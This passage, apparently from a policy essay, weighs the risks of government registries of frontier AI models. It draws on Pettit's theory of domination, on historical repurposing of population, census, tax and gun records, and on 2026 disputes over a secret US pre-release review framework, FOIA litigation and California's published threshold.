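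Leicht describes a ratchet in which part of the government overreaches, critics push it back to a softer measure, and the softer measure stays. The Fable episode fits his description well, since the export controls ended but the promises Anthropic made in exchange stayed. Hadfield's hopes for her registry also show how a small institution might grow. She would like it to be the "seed crystal" for any regulatory agency that the evidence turns out to justify. Her recommendation is sensible if the agency is a good idea, but a critic who fears the agency will also be wary of the registry.

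Leicht adds a reason why control over AI might last longer than control over earlier technologies. A government with the most advanced AI could use it to look for others who were building something similar, and could track where advanced chips went, whereas printing pamphlets did not help anyone stop others from printing them. If he is right, the usual hope that a technology will become harder to control as it gets cheaper is less justified for AI.

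One reply is that a register meets only one of Scott's four conditions for disaster. A would-be tyrant who inherits a list of AI models does not also inherit an authoritarian state or a weak civil society. This is a good reply to predictions of catastrophe but a weaker one to the claim about domination, because even in a country with a free press and regular elections, an official can dominate a company and its customers if nobody checks her in this one matter.

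The third premise also overlooks how quickly records about models go out of date. A person's religion or birthplace stays the same for life, so a population register that lists it will be as useful to a persecutor in 30 years as it is today, whereas an entry for a frontier model is out of date within a year or two. A tyrant in 2046 would learn almost nothing from the test results of 2026, but he could use the duty to report, the office with its trained staff and the companies' habit of answering. Historical cases in which governments put old files to new uses are therefore a better guide to registers of people than to registers of models. The premise would be more accurate if it were about offices and duties instead of records.

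### Nobody reliably checks the officials

The best recent evidence for the fourth premise comes from the same executive order. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the threshold for a "covered frontier model" is classified, so the government can widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public or consulting anyone. The firm also wonders whether officials will use the review period to extract concessions or impose what it calls soft mandates. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for the classified tests and the voluntary framework. According to Leicht, the administration then refused to publish its framework.

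Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Fortune (2026) that the United States has "regulation without transparent or complete rules", and that businesses can't plan without rules. TNW (2026) observed that the country now has great power over which models reach the world but has put very little of that power in writing. But in the same article, Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, said he felt "good" about the block on Fable and that Europeans had mistaken a security decision for hostility.

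Secrecy may also reinforce itself. Leicht expects intelligence agencies to argue that only they have the knowledge to oversee AI, and outsiders will find this hard to dispute because they aren't allowed to read the relevant information. He still wants government oversight, but shared among several bodies. He would like to keep civilian agencies involved, have Congress pass a law soon and let independent evaluators build up more expertise than the NSA has.

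Every law disappoints somebody. Under Pettit's tough-luck test, a state doesn't dominate the people it governs if the losers have reason to think they were merely unlucky, and not that someone hostile or indifferent to them had the power to decide. A company can calculate whether its model exceeds a published number of operations, but if the threshold is classified, it can't tell whether it was covered because of its model or because of its quarrel with the administration. A classified threshold therefore fails Pettit's test even if the NSA is perfectly fair.

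However, this is evidence about a secret threshold in a voluntary scheme, not about registries in general. California, New York and Illinois put their thresholds in statutes that anyone can read. Published rules and courts may at least partly restrain the officials who apply the thresholds.

Pettit's theory makes a further reply hard to avoid, which is that the state is not the only possible dominator. He gives corporations with bargaining power over communities as an example of private domination, and he thinks people need laws and a state to protect them from it. He also recognizes that any state strong enough to protect them will probably be strong enough to dominate them itself. In his essay, Howard similarly feared that companies with access to the full models would know far more than the governments trying to restrain them, and that a company controlling what people read through a secret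 model could shape what they believe.

Suppose such a company quietly adjusts its model to favour its own products and political allies. If officials can't find out, users have only the company's goodwill to rely on, like the slave of the kindly master. Keeping the state ignorant would protect users from unchecked state power but leave them under the company's unchecked power. The fourth premise could still be true, since officials who protect people from a company may themselves be unchecked. But a critic can't conclude from the four premises alone that there should be no registry. She also has to compare the two kinds of domination, and the result may differ between a small start-up and a firm with a billion users.

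A confidential registry is only a partial remedy for the users because they don't see the entries. They gain something if officials read the entries and act on their behalf, but nothing if those officials are the friends in politics.

### Two registers with the same data

Two countries could each keep a register of the same 40 models, with identical entries that only officials can read. In the first country, deleting an entry has no legal effect, and customers keep using the model. In the second, businesses may use only registered models, so an official can take a model off the market by deleting its entry, which is Hadfield's off-switch with as little procedure as possible.

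A minister in each country takes a dislike to the head of one of the companies. The minister in the first country can read about his model's weaknesses and leak them to a friendly journalist, or look for some other law to use against him. The minister in the second can do all of that, and can also have the model's entry deleted within hours.

The first premise is equally true in both countries, because a minister who wants to be selective needs the same information in each. So is the second, since the data are the same and equally well organised. The third is almost unaffected, because the entries last just as long, although a later government in the second country inherits a switch along with the files. The main difference is in the fourth premise, in what "the capacity they have gained" includes. In the first country it is only knowledge, but in the second it is also a quick way to hurt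 someone, so a failure to check it matters much more.

Suppose the second country changes its law so that a deletion lapses after three days unless a judge confirms it, and an official who deletes an entry out of spite loses her job. The minister can still delete entries, but doing so is now difficult and dangerous, which are the two obstacles in Pettit's definition. Suppose too that the first country has an export law under which a ministry's letter takes effect at once, without consultation. The company in the first country may then be more dominated than the company in the second, even though the first country's register is harmless on paper. In June 2026 the United States was much like the first country, except that it had no register.

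The reply "Information is not authority" is therefore complete only where officials have no other means of applying pressure, which is roughly true of the first register but not of most governments.

The two registers also differ less than they seem to, because a legislature can turn one into the other. Collecting 40 sets of test results from reluctant companies might take a year or more, which would give opponents time to organise. Once the entries exist, the legislature can reproduce the second country's law by adding one clause that forbids customers to use an unregistered model. Critics who accept the first register should watch for that clause and its provisions on judges.

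## What governments did with earlier registers

Repurposing is the use of a record for a purpose other than the one officials collected it for. Critics of AI registries rely on the premise that records outlast the purposes and governments behind them, which can be tested against past registers. Some notorious cases support the premise, though less simply than people often suppose. In other cases, legislators refused to let officials compile a register at all, and in still others, people suffered because officials had no good record of them.

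### The Dutch population register

In January 1941 Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who governed the occupied Netherlands for Hitler, ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register, and hardly anyone refused. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) puts the number who registered at 160,820, of whom the Nazis classed 140,001 as Jewish. Only 27 per cent of that group survived the occupation, compared with 60 per cent of Jews in Belgium and 75 per cent in France.

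Dutch clerks copied the answers onto each person's card in the population register, which already covered almost every resident. A national inspectorate in The Hague then made two card catalogues of Jews, and one went to the German agency that chose whom to send to the transit camp at Westerbork. This work took months, and the German security police did not want to wait, so they told municipalities, province by province, to send in their own lists. The Amsterdam map that Scott discusses, which dates from May of that year, has one dot for every ten Jews. The city's statisticians based it on the new registration and the older population and business registers.

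The harmful record was therefore only partly old. The occupiers asked about ancestry themselves, intending to use the answers as they did. They took over a nearly complete list of residents from the Dutch state, along with the clerks who kept it up to date and a population used to answering official questions.

The historian J. C. H. Blom considered thorough registration, together with identity cards that were hard to forge, among the most important reasons why so few Dutch Jews survived. Croes disagrees, based on a study he carried out with Peter Tammes. They checked the lists that municipalities had drawn up for the Germans against a memorial book of the dead, and counted anyone missing from the book as a survivor. This covered 126,619 people in 306 of the 496 municipalities with Jewish inhabitants. They found a survival rate of 29.6 per cent, which is slightly too high because one wrong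 birth date in either source was enough for a victim to be counted as a survivor.

Every municipality had registered its Jews in the same way, but survival varied widely. About 25 per cent of the Jews on the lists survived in Amsterdam, 46 per cent in the city of Utrecht, 52 per cent in Enschede and 12 per cent in Winschoten. In the 47 municipalities with at least 100 Jewish inhabitants, survival was lower where more of the local police were pro-German. It was higher where more Catholics lived and where more Jews had converted to Christianity. The link with conversion probably arose because converts knew Christians who could help other Jews too.

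Croes thinks the ferocity of the hunt for people in hiding is a likelier explanation than the register. A gang of 54 Dutch Nazis in Amsterdam caught about 8,370 Jews for bounties. The security police bureau in Amsterdam arrested ten times as many people in hiding, relative to the number of Jews in its district, as the bureau in Maastricht, in Limburg province. The pursuers caught roughly 10 per cent of the Jews who hid in Limburg, about a third of the Amsterdam rate, according to JTA's *In eye of Nazi storm, Dutch Jews found unlikely refuge* (2014).

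This is good evidence that a list alone did not determine who survived, since somebody had to use it. But Croes goes too far when he concludes that near-complete registration cannot explain the country's low survival rate. A cause that is the same in every town can't explain why the towns differ, but it can lower survival in all of them. If the whole country had kept worse records, more people might have survived in both Winschoten and Enschede. Testing that would mean comparing the Netherlands with countries that kept worse records, such as Belgium and France, but those countries also had a different kind of German administration and an earlier resistance. The register probably made the deportations quicker, but nobody knows by how much.

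A government may be unable to get rid of a register even when it sincerely wants to. After the Second World War, the Dutch authorities destroyed the central registration forms, and in April 1946 they told municipalities to send in every population card marked with a J to be destroyed. But many municipalities had kept copies of the lists they made for the Germans, and Croes and Tammes worked from those copies some sixty years later.

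### The 1940 US census

In 1942 the United States sent more than 110,000 people of Japanese origin from the West Coast to ten internment camps, where they spent one to three years (Arellano-Bover 2021, *Displacement, Diversity, and Mobility*). The government had counted them in an ordinary census two years earlier.

On 14 November 1941, about three weeks before Pearl Harbor, the presidential adviser John Franklin Carter asked for the census figures on people of Japanese descent "right down to counties", in a memorandum that Anderson and Seltzer quote. He pointed out that each district was compiling its own figures, which took a great deal of work, when the census already had them. Any efficient administrator would make the same argument, which is a reason to expect repurposing wherever a usable record exists. Carter's argument also suggests that the census saved the government labour more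 than it made the internment possible.

The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer presented the evidence of the Census Bureau's cooperation in papers from 2000 and 2007, according to History News Network. Much of what the bureau supplied was tables counting the Japanese Americans in each small area. The army cleared the coast district by district, posting notices that ordered everyone of Japanese ancestry to report, so it needed these counts more than names. A rule that keeps each person's answers confidential therefore does little to protect a group.

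The Census Bureau also handed over names. In 1943 it gave the Secret Service details of 79 Japanese Americans in the Washington area after a man allegedly threatened President Roosevelt. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reports Seltzer's finding that the alleged threat was already 17 months old, and that the man had been hospitalized with schizophrenia in the meantime.

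People had answered the 1940 census under a promise of confidentiality, but the Second War Powers Act of 1942 made the disclosures legal, according to Fordham University, where Seltzer worked. Roosevelt was president both when enumerators asked the questions and when the army used the answers, so the premise that records outlast governments is too narrow. The government that collects a record may also repurpose it, and the legislature that promised confidentiality may release officials from the promise.

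In 2004, news broke that the US Census Bureau had prepared special tables on Arab Americans for the Department of Homeland Security. The bureau had used public data and broken no law, but the news still caused an outcry. A bureau spokeswoman later told the Los Angeles Times (2007) that privacy protections had become far stronger since the Second World War. Those protections mostly covered individual answers, which the tables did not reveal.

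### Tax addresses and immigration enforcement

Congress wrote the confidentiality rules for US tax records after the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of taxpayers' information under President Nixon. The rules stop the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing this information with other agencies except under strict conditions. One exception covers criminal investigations unrelated to tax. In April 2025 the Trump administration relied on it for an agreement that let Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) ask the IRS for people's addresses.

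That June, ICE asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS supplied 47,289, or 3.7 per cent. *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax matters (TIGTA), explains how the matching worked. The law requires an agency asking for information about a taxpayer to supply the taxpayer's address. The IRS's program checked only that ICE's address field contained a five- or nine-digit number, which might be a postcode, so entries like "no address provided" followed by 99999 got through. A judge remarked that ICE could have written "Don't Care 12345" and still received an address, according to Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses*.

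The IRS made about 90 per cent of its matches to ICE's request by name and taxpayer number, without comparing addresses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). The IRS estimates that ICE's request contained a defective address for fewer than 5 per cent of the people whose addresses the IRS disclosed, or at most about 2,400 people.

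The program was also sometimes too strict. Where ICE had no taxpayer number, the program could reject a match because one agency had written "AVENUE" and the other "AVE". Where ICE did have a number, a missing space in a first name could cause a rejection. TIGTA did not count how many people these differences protected, so the low figure of 3.7 per cent is weak evidence that the privacy law worked. Some people avoided a match because the two agencies had no common format for names and streets, an obstacle that standard records remove.

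Three lawsuits followed, and they attacked different things:

- *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* challenged the agreement itself. In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to block it, holding that the tax code probably does let the IRS disclose an address in response to a valid request.
- *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS* challenged the way the IRS had carried out the agreement. A judge blocked further sharing in November 2025 except in strict compliance with the law, and the same appeals court upheld the order on 8 September 2026.
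- A case in Massachusetts produced an order in February 2026 that forbids ICE and its parent department to look at or use the addresses they already have. The government appealed.

The September ruling gave two main reasons. The IRS had not made ICE supply an address, and it had not restricted disclosure to officials "personally and directly engaged" in a criminal case, as the statute requires. The government had told the trial judge that one ICE employee received all of the roughly 47,000 responses. Judge Cornelia Pillard said the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review" (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*).

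The appeals court in Boston heard the Massachusetts case on 7 October. Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that the judges repeatedly suggested the government's reading of the exception could let it seek nearly anyone's tax records. For now, the agreement stands, but ICE can't use the data it obtained. The IRS can send more only if ICE makes requests that meet the statute's conditions, which would be laborious to do for a million people.

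The conditions in the statute held up better than the protection that depended on IRS practice. The IRS had followed a policy of strict confidentiality for years, but dropped it soon after its political leadership changed. In *CTR v IRS Opinion* (2025), the trial judge criticised the agency for doing so without a reasoned explanation. But in the first case the appeals court gave little weight to the agency's earlier, narrower reading of the law. The rulings also came too late to prevent the transfer. The IRS reported the results to ICE in August 2025, more than three months before the first order against it and 13 months before the appeals court ruled.

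Security checks did not stop the transfer either. The IRS had reviewed ICE's safeguards for tax data in 2023 and found shortcomings. TIGTA found that some of these were still uncorrected when the IRS sent the addresses, and that ICE had not filed a plan to correct them before signing the agreement. TIGTA's questions did prompt the IRS to re-examine its matches, admit in court that some were defective, and ask the Department of Homeland Security for help fixing the problem.

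Immigration officials have meanwhile tried to buy taxpayer numbers from private companies, according to coverage cited in TaxProf Blog's *TIGTA* (2026). Critics describe this as a way around the court orders, and an order against one agency can do little about a second copy of the data held by private companies. Since most of the 2025 matches depended on taxpayer numbers, the purchases could also make any future request to the IRS more productive.

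### The register that Congress forbade

American gun owners have persuaded Congress to stop a central register before it starts. In 1978 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) proposed that gun dealers send it quarterly reports of their sales. Congress refused to pay for this, and its budget laws have since barred the bureau from centralising dealers' records. The Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986 also permanently banned any new federal rule that would create a system for registering guns, their owners or their sales, but an older register of machine guns and a few other weapons continued.

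The records still exist, but they are scattered. Each dealer keeps a form for every sale. When police find a gun at a crime scene, the bureau asks the manufacturer which wholesaler or dealer received it, then follows the chain to the shop that sold it. Dealers who go out of business must send their records to the bureau, which stores them as images that its staff can't search by a buyer's name. Tracing a gun this way is slow, and the ban's supporters knew it would be.

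In *Firearms Data* (2016), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked whether the bureau had complied with the budget restriction. It found 25 databases related to firearms, 16 of which held information about buyers, and examined four of them closely. Two complied fully, and the other two had not always complied. In one of those, the bureau had kept sales records from closed dealers on a single server of its own. It removed them in March 2016, during the audit.

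The audit can support either side of the argument about registries. Thirty years after the ban, the United States still had no searchable national list of gun owners, despite having had presidents of both parties. But an agency under close and often hostile supervision had still drifted into violating the ban, and establishing this required auditors with access to its systems. The ban also leaves the stored images in place, and ordinary software could make them searchable, so gun owners are protected largely by the law and their ability to defend it.

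### When a record helps the person in it

From 1538 the English crown required every parish to record baptisms, marriages and burials. In *The Right of Registration* (2007), the historian Simon Szreter argues that ordinary people came to use these entries to prove their identity and parentage. That helped them defend an inheritance and, once the Elizabethan poor laws had made each parish responsible for its own poor, claim relief. He thinks this security made it easier for people to move in search of work and so contributed to England's economic growth.

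He argues from history and doesn't measure how many claims succeeded because of an entry in a register. One country's growth over three centuries has too many possible causes for anyone to credit the registers with a particular share. It is easier to accept the more modest claim that poor people had a practical use for official proof of identity. The same poor laws also let parish officers send a destitute newcomer back to the parish that was legally responsible for him.

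The parish registers were also slowly repurposed. When they began, many people suspected that the king wanted to tax christenings and weddings. He imposed no such tax, but 157 years later, in 1695, Parliament imposed duties on births, marriages and burials to pay for a war with France.

Volha Charnysh's *Explaining Out-Group Bias in Weak States* (2022) uses original data on government aid during the Russian famine of 1891–1892. Districts with a larger Muslim population had higher famine mortality and received less generous aid. The empire had long governed Muslims through religious intermediaries, so its officials knew less about them and collected less tax from them. Much of the relief was food loans, and Charnysh argues that officials withheld aid partly because they doubted they could recover the loans from communities they knew little about.

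Prejudice is the obvious alternative explanation. Charnysh's main evidence against it is that aid did not vary with the presence of other minorities, who were more legible and paid more tax. This weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because officials may have been more hostile to Muslims than to other minorities. District figures also can't show which households went without food. Even so, the study is useful evidence against the idea that people are safest when the state knows least about them. It also portrays officials as self-interested, since they gave more generously where they expected repayment.

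### What separates the cases

| Case | Record | What changed | Legal barrier | Power of the people recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 1941 | Residents and addresses, with new data on ancestry | Foreign occupation | None that the occupiers respected | Very little, though some could hide |
| US census, 1942–1943 | Counts for small areas, and some names | War, under the same president | Confidentiality, which Congress suspended | Little |
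| US tax addresses, 2025 | Last known addresses | An election | A statute, which courts enforced after the transfer | Little alone, but advocacy groups sued |
| US gun sales, since 1986 | Buyers' details, mostly left with dealers | Several changes of president | A ban on a central register | Great |
| English parishes, from 1538 | Baptisms, marriages and burials | The cost of a war | None of importance | Modest, but people could use the entries themselves |

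Addresses and tables of residents by county became dangerous because officials had a new purpose and could link the records to it. The sensitivity of the data explains less than one might expect, since an address is on every letter a person receives and a county table identifies nobody. A legislature that protects only the fields that look sensitive today is guessing what later officials will want.

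A change of regime isn't necessary either. The Dutch case involved a conquest, but the tax case required only an ordinary election, and the census case required no election. Emergencies matter at least as much as changes of regime, because they give a sitting government new aims and make legislators willing to lift old restrictions.

Legal barriers seem to matter, and the kind of barrier matters most. Congress suspended a promise of confidentiality, and new leaders dropped the IRS policy. Judges could enforce detailed conditions in a statute, but only after the data had been transferred. The ban on a central gun register has worked best because it left new officials with no central list to share.

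But gun owners had the political power to obtain the gun law. They are numerous, organised and spread across many constituencies, and they could punish legislators who ignored them. Japanese Americans in 1942 were a small minority, and US law barred most of the immigrants among them from becoming citizens and voting. It is therefore hard to say how much of the difference in outcomes is due to the gun law and how much to the power of the people who obtained it.

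A handful of famous cases also can't show how often repurposing happens, because historians have little reason to write about a register that officials used only for its stated purpose. The cases do support a revised version of the critics' premise. When a central record exists and officials acquire a new aim, reusing the record takes little effort, and they are likely to try it unless someone can impose consequences on them for doing so.

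### From persons to companies

A company cannot suffer the gravest harms in these cases, such as imprisonment in camps. A developer whose test results reach the wrong department stands to lose money, secrets or a market. But some fields in an AI registry concern people. New York's disclosure statement will name significant owners and contacts. An incident report might describe an employee's mistake or a user's conversations with a model. The export order against Anthropic in June 2026 applied to foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, so keeping a list of a laboratory's engineers and their citizenship would be dangerous. The lessons from registers of persons apply directly to such fields, and legislators can respond by requiring as few of them as possible.

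A company with billions of dollars can afford better lawyers than taxpayers or immigrants can, but if it needs permits, contracts and goodwill from the government, it may give way even when it has a strong case. Anthropic switched off Fable within hours of receiving the government's letter, and a customer, rather than Anthropic, went to court. A few laboratories also don't have the votes that got gun owners their ban.

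A register of only a few companies also lacks the protection that aggregation normally gives people in a census. A statistical office can publish averages for a town of 50,000 without revealing much about any resident. If a table covers only two developers, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. The US draft rule of 2024 would have covered at most 15 companies, so combining their answers would have hidden very little from an informed rival or an official who wanted to identify one of them.

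Entries about models go out of date much faster than people's addresses, which limits what a later government could do with them but also makes slow remedies less useful. The appeals court ruled on the tax addresses 13 months after the IRS had sent them to ICE. In that time, a leaked account of a model's weaknesses or of a planned release would have done most of its damage. A remedy that prevents disclosure or arrives within days would therefore help a company far more than a correct judgment the following year.

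Repurposing a register can also make its data less reliable. Anderson told Scientific American that statistical agencies need a firewall between themselves and the agencies that tax, regulate and investigate. She gave the example of a business that provides figures for national economic statistics, then learns that the antitrust division has them. It won't provide them at the next census. AI registries would be especially vulnerable because they depend heavily on what developers choose to report about their own tests. The draft federal rule had no such firewall, since the same reports were meant to inform both safety policy and military supply.

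The case for protective use changes too. A labourer could benefit from his own baptism entry in the parish register. With an AI registry, most of the risk of misuse falls on developers, while most of the benefit goes to people who use the models or might be harmed by them. This is common in regulation and isn't an objection to it, but it gives developers less reason than Szreter's parishioners had to want their entries complete.

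The gun laws suggest a design for the more sensitive material. Developers could keep full test records themselves in a standard format, and officials could request a particular record if they stated a reason. The central register would contain little more than names and models. This would greatly reduce what a hostile government could inherit or an official could pass on. But officials who learned of a dangerous ability in one model would have to ask each developer about its models, which is practical only while there are few developers.

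## The reply that visible oversight can be contested

Critics of AI registries tend to compare a country that has one with a country whose officials leave AI companies alone. Defenders of published oversight reply that officials are unlikely to leave alone an industry whose products can break into computer networks. The reply has four steps:

1. Governments will act on powerful AI whether or not they have a registry.
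2. Officials who act under a published law leave rules, reasons and records behind them.
3. Companies, courts, legislators and the press can use these to challenge the officials.
4. Critics should therefore compare a registry with hidden control, and not with an absence of control.

Events in the United States in 2026 fit the claim that governments will act anyway. Without a registry, the federal government forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, persuaded OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 models, and excluded Anthropic's Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. One administration's conduct over a few months can't show what every government will do, but a major power seems very unlikely to ignore a new tool for cyberattacks.

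For the conclusion to follow from the four steps, a registry law must also replace some of the hidden control instead of adding to it. Creating a registry would not repeal the export laws, so officials might use both. Constitutional law gives defenders a partial answer. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills to avert a strike, and Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. If Congress sets out how officials may halt an AI model, a president will find it harder to claim that he may do it some other way. But under Jackson's reasoning, a president could still use another power that Congress has granted, such as export control. A registry law would therefore displace hidden control only if it spelled out which older powers officials may no longer use on AI models.

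### How a published rule becomes open to challenge

Suppose the Commerce Department decided to make developers register their models. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law on how federal agencies make decisions, it would normally go through these stages:

1. The department publishes a draft in the Federal Register and names the law that gives it the power to act.
2. Anyone may send comments, usually for 30 to 60 days. The department allowed 30 days for its draft rule on training runs in 2024.
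3. The department publishes the final rule with its reasons, and has to answer the significant objections.
4. A company or person whom the rule harms can ask a federal court to strike it down.

Each stage supplies material for the next. An engineer might comment that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations will miss models as capable as the ones it covers. If the department ignores her, a company can argue in court that the rule is "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means that the department overlooked something important or did not connect its decision to the evidence. The judge considers the reasons the department gave at the time, so its lawyers can't defend the rule with better ones they thought of later.

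Two other checks do not depend on a rule. Congress can hold hearings, subpoena documents and testimony, and refuse to fund a programme. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason. The agency normally has 20 working days to answer. It may withhold material under nine exemptions, including those for classified documents, confidential business information and internal deliberations, but it must release whatever it can separate from the exempt parts. If the requester sues, the agency has to justify its refusals to a judge, usually with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record without revealing its contents.

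Officials can avoid much of this, because a published law requires them to give reasons and keep records only where legislators have written that in. The Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies skip the comment stage for military and foreign affairs. The Supreme Court has held that the president is not an agency, so he can sign an executive order without publishing a draft. The 2018 export-control law exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's main requirements, including those on judicial review, although a company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution. When the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable, it was acting under a published law but owed the public no draft, no comment period and very little explanation.

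### Pettit's conditions for contestation

In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit sets three conditions for people to be able to contest effectively a decision that goes against their interests or convictions. Officials must have made the decision on grounds that others can examine and dispute. The people affected must have a channel for their objections, even if they have little money and few votes. And a forum must hear the objections impartially and respond to them. Depending on the matter, this may be a court, a parliament or an ombudsman. Pettit does not require people to have consented to the decision, since no state could get everybody's consent to everything.

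Pettit contrasts such decisions with bargains, in which each side gets what its strength allows. Outsiders can do little about a bargain, because nobody claims it rests on reasons they could accept. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable in return for promises from Anthropic. Both sides may have been content with the deal, but a rival who thought Anthropic had promised too little, or a customer who thought the government had asked for too much, could only complain.

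The conditions have to be met together. To contest a rule effectively, a company must both know the rule and have a court to go to.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directed several departments to devise a classified test of models' hacking and other cyber abilities, which the NSA would use to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could let officials examine such a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other "trusted partners", organisations that get early access partly to strengthen their defences. The public launch may come later still.

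The order states that it creates no licensing requirement and gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government. Executive orders routinely include the second disclaimer, but it matters more here because Congress has passed no law on the framework that could provide such rights instead.

Officials finished the framework at the end of July and discussed it with more than ten companies at the White House on 4 August. The White House confirmed that it would give the details only to the companies that attended, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Most of what the public knows comes from leaks, which Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) summarises. The framework reportedly covers only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. Officials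 from several parts of the administration examine the model in a high-security environment that logs every use, and the company must restrict its own employees' access during the examination.

The order makes the test and the threshold secret but, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out, not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" such things to everyone.

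There is a reasonable case for some of this secrecy. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train their models on them, and foreign governments would learn what American officials fear most. The pass mark is less sensitive, because officials could publish it without revealing the questions. The review procedure is less sensitive still. It is hard to see how an enemy could exploit knowing how long a review lasts or what criteria officials use to choose a trusted partner.

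The White House denied in June that it was overseeing all new models and said that doing so would be government overreach, according to PBS. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, told PBS that he welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that the order was vague about how models would be chosen. Other observers doubt that the scheme is voluntary. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, described it to Yicai as a system of soft compliance, because a company cannot refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, treats the framework as, in effect, a licensing system.

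The scheme does badly on Pettit's conditions. The companies at the White House meeting know some of the grounds on which officials will act. But Ropes & Gray notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria. The order creates no channel for objections and no body to hear them.

Courts may be reluctant to fill the gap. In August 2026 the Supreme Court voted six to three to dismiss several states' case against the administration's directives on postal ballots. CyberScoop's *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules* (2026) reports that the majority held the states could not sue because the disputed sections demanded nothing "of anyone outside the executive branch". Government lawyers could make a similar argument about an order that tells departments to design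 a voluntary scheme.

### The request for the framework

FOIA was the obvious route for outsiders because people who request records under it do not have to show that a decision harmed them. On 7 August Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates against what it regards as abuses of executive power, sent requests to four federal bodies for the text of the framework, its legal authority and the names of the companies taking part. The group's reasons were partly about trust. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argued that an administration with a record of retaliating against AI companies should not expect the public to assume its good faith.

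One of the four, the Office of the National Cyber Director, said it would need more than 20 days because it had few people to search for the records. The group sued on 1 September. Its lawyers argued that late disclosure would be close to useless, since officials apply the rules to each new model before anyone outside can examine them. They also wanted the text in time for votes in California's legislature and a debate in Congress about the law on sharing cyber threat information.

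More than two dozen organisations from the left and right also wrote to the White House that September to press for the framework's publication, according to Semafor (2026). The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute. The White House had still not published the framework by mid-October.

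The lawsuit got the government to send 132 pages by the middle of September. Marcus (2026), who received copies from the group, thought they revealed the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in response, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal.

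With its refusal, the government had to supply an index, and the index is informative:

- The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- Another 28 records are messages to AI laboratories, naming the trusted partners that officials had cleared for early access to a model. The earliest dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework.
- On the legal authority for the scheme, the government pointed to a single record, a draft executive order from 24 May. Trump signed the final order nine days later.

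Outsiders can therefore tell that officials were deciding who could use new models before they had finished writing the rules, and that the government's search found no separate legal analysis of the finished scheme. The White House had announced neither fact, so even an unsuccessful request made the government's conduct somewhat easier to observe.

Some of the grounds for refusal look open to challenge. The national security exemption covers only properly classified documents, but a White House official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified. The government also relied on the exemption for internal deliberations and legal advice, which does not seem to fit a finished framework that officials had already discussed with a group of companies. The government has a better case for withholding the partners' names, because officials worked from confidential lists of the laboratories'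 customers, and publishing the names would help thieves identify organisations with early access to powerful hacking tools. But this does not justify withholding the criteria for choosing the partners.

As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims. Twelve weeks after its request, Protect Democracy had only the framework's title, date and length.

### California's published threshold

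California's act on frontier models gives outsiders much more to work with, as a comparison with the federal order makes clear.

| | Executive Order 14409 | California's act |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the threshold | The NSA, and developers or researchers whom officials choose to tell | Everyone |
| Who knows the other rules | Officials and the companies they briefed | Everyone |
| Who can sue | Nobody under the order, though anyone can sue for records under FOIA | The attorney general, for penalties; employees, if a developer retaliates against them for reporting a danger |
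| What the public learns | Leaks, and an index of withheld records | Safety frameworks, model reports and, from 2027, a yearly summary of incidents |
| What officials can do | On paper, examine a model if the developer agrees | Seek penalties from a developer that breaks its duties |

People can dispute California's reporting threshold because it is public. Anyone who thinks it absurd that the attack on Hugging Face fell below that threshold can read the definition in the statute and ask legislators to change it. Nobody outside the government and a few laboratories could dispute the NSA's threshold in the same way.

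The comparison makes California look better than it should. Its officials can't stop a release, so they make few decisions that a developer would badly want to contest. Publishing the threshold also lets a company deliberately keep its models just below it, which it couldn't do if the threshold were secret. The NSA may therefore catch models that California's law misses, but developers have to guess what its threshold is.

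### Reports that only officials read

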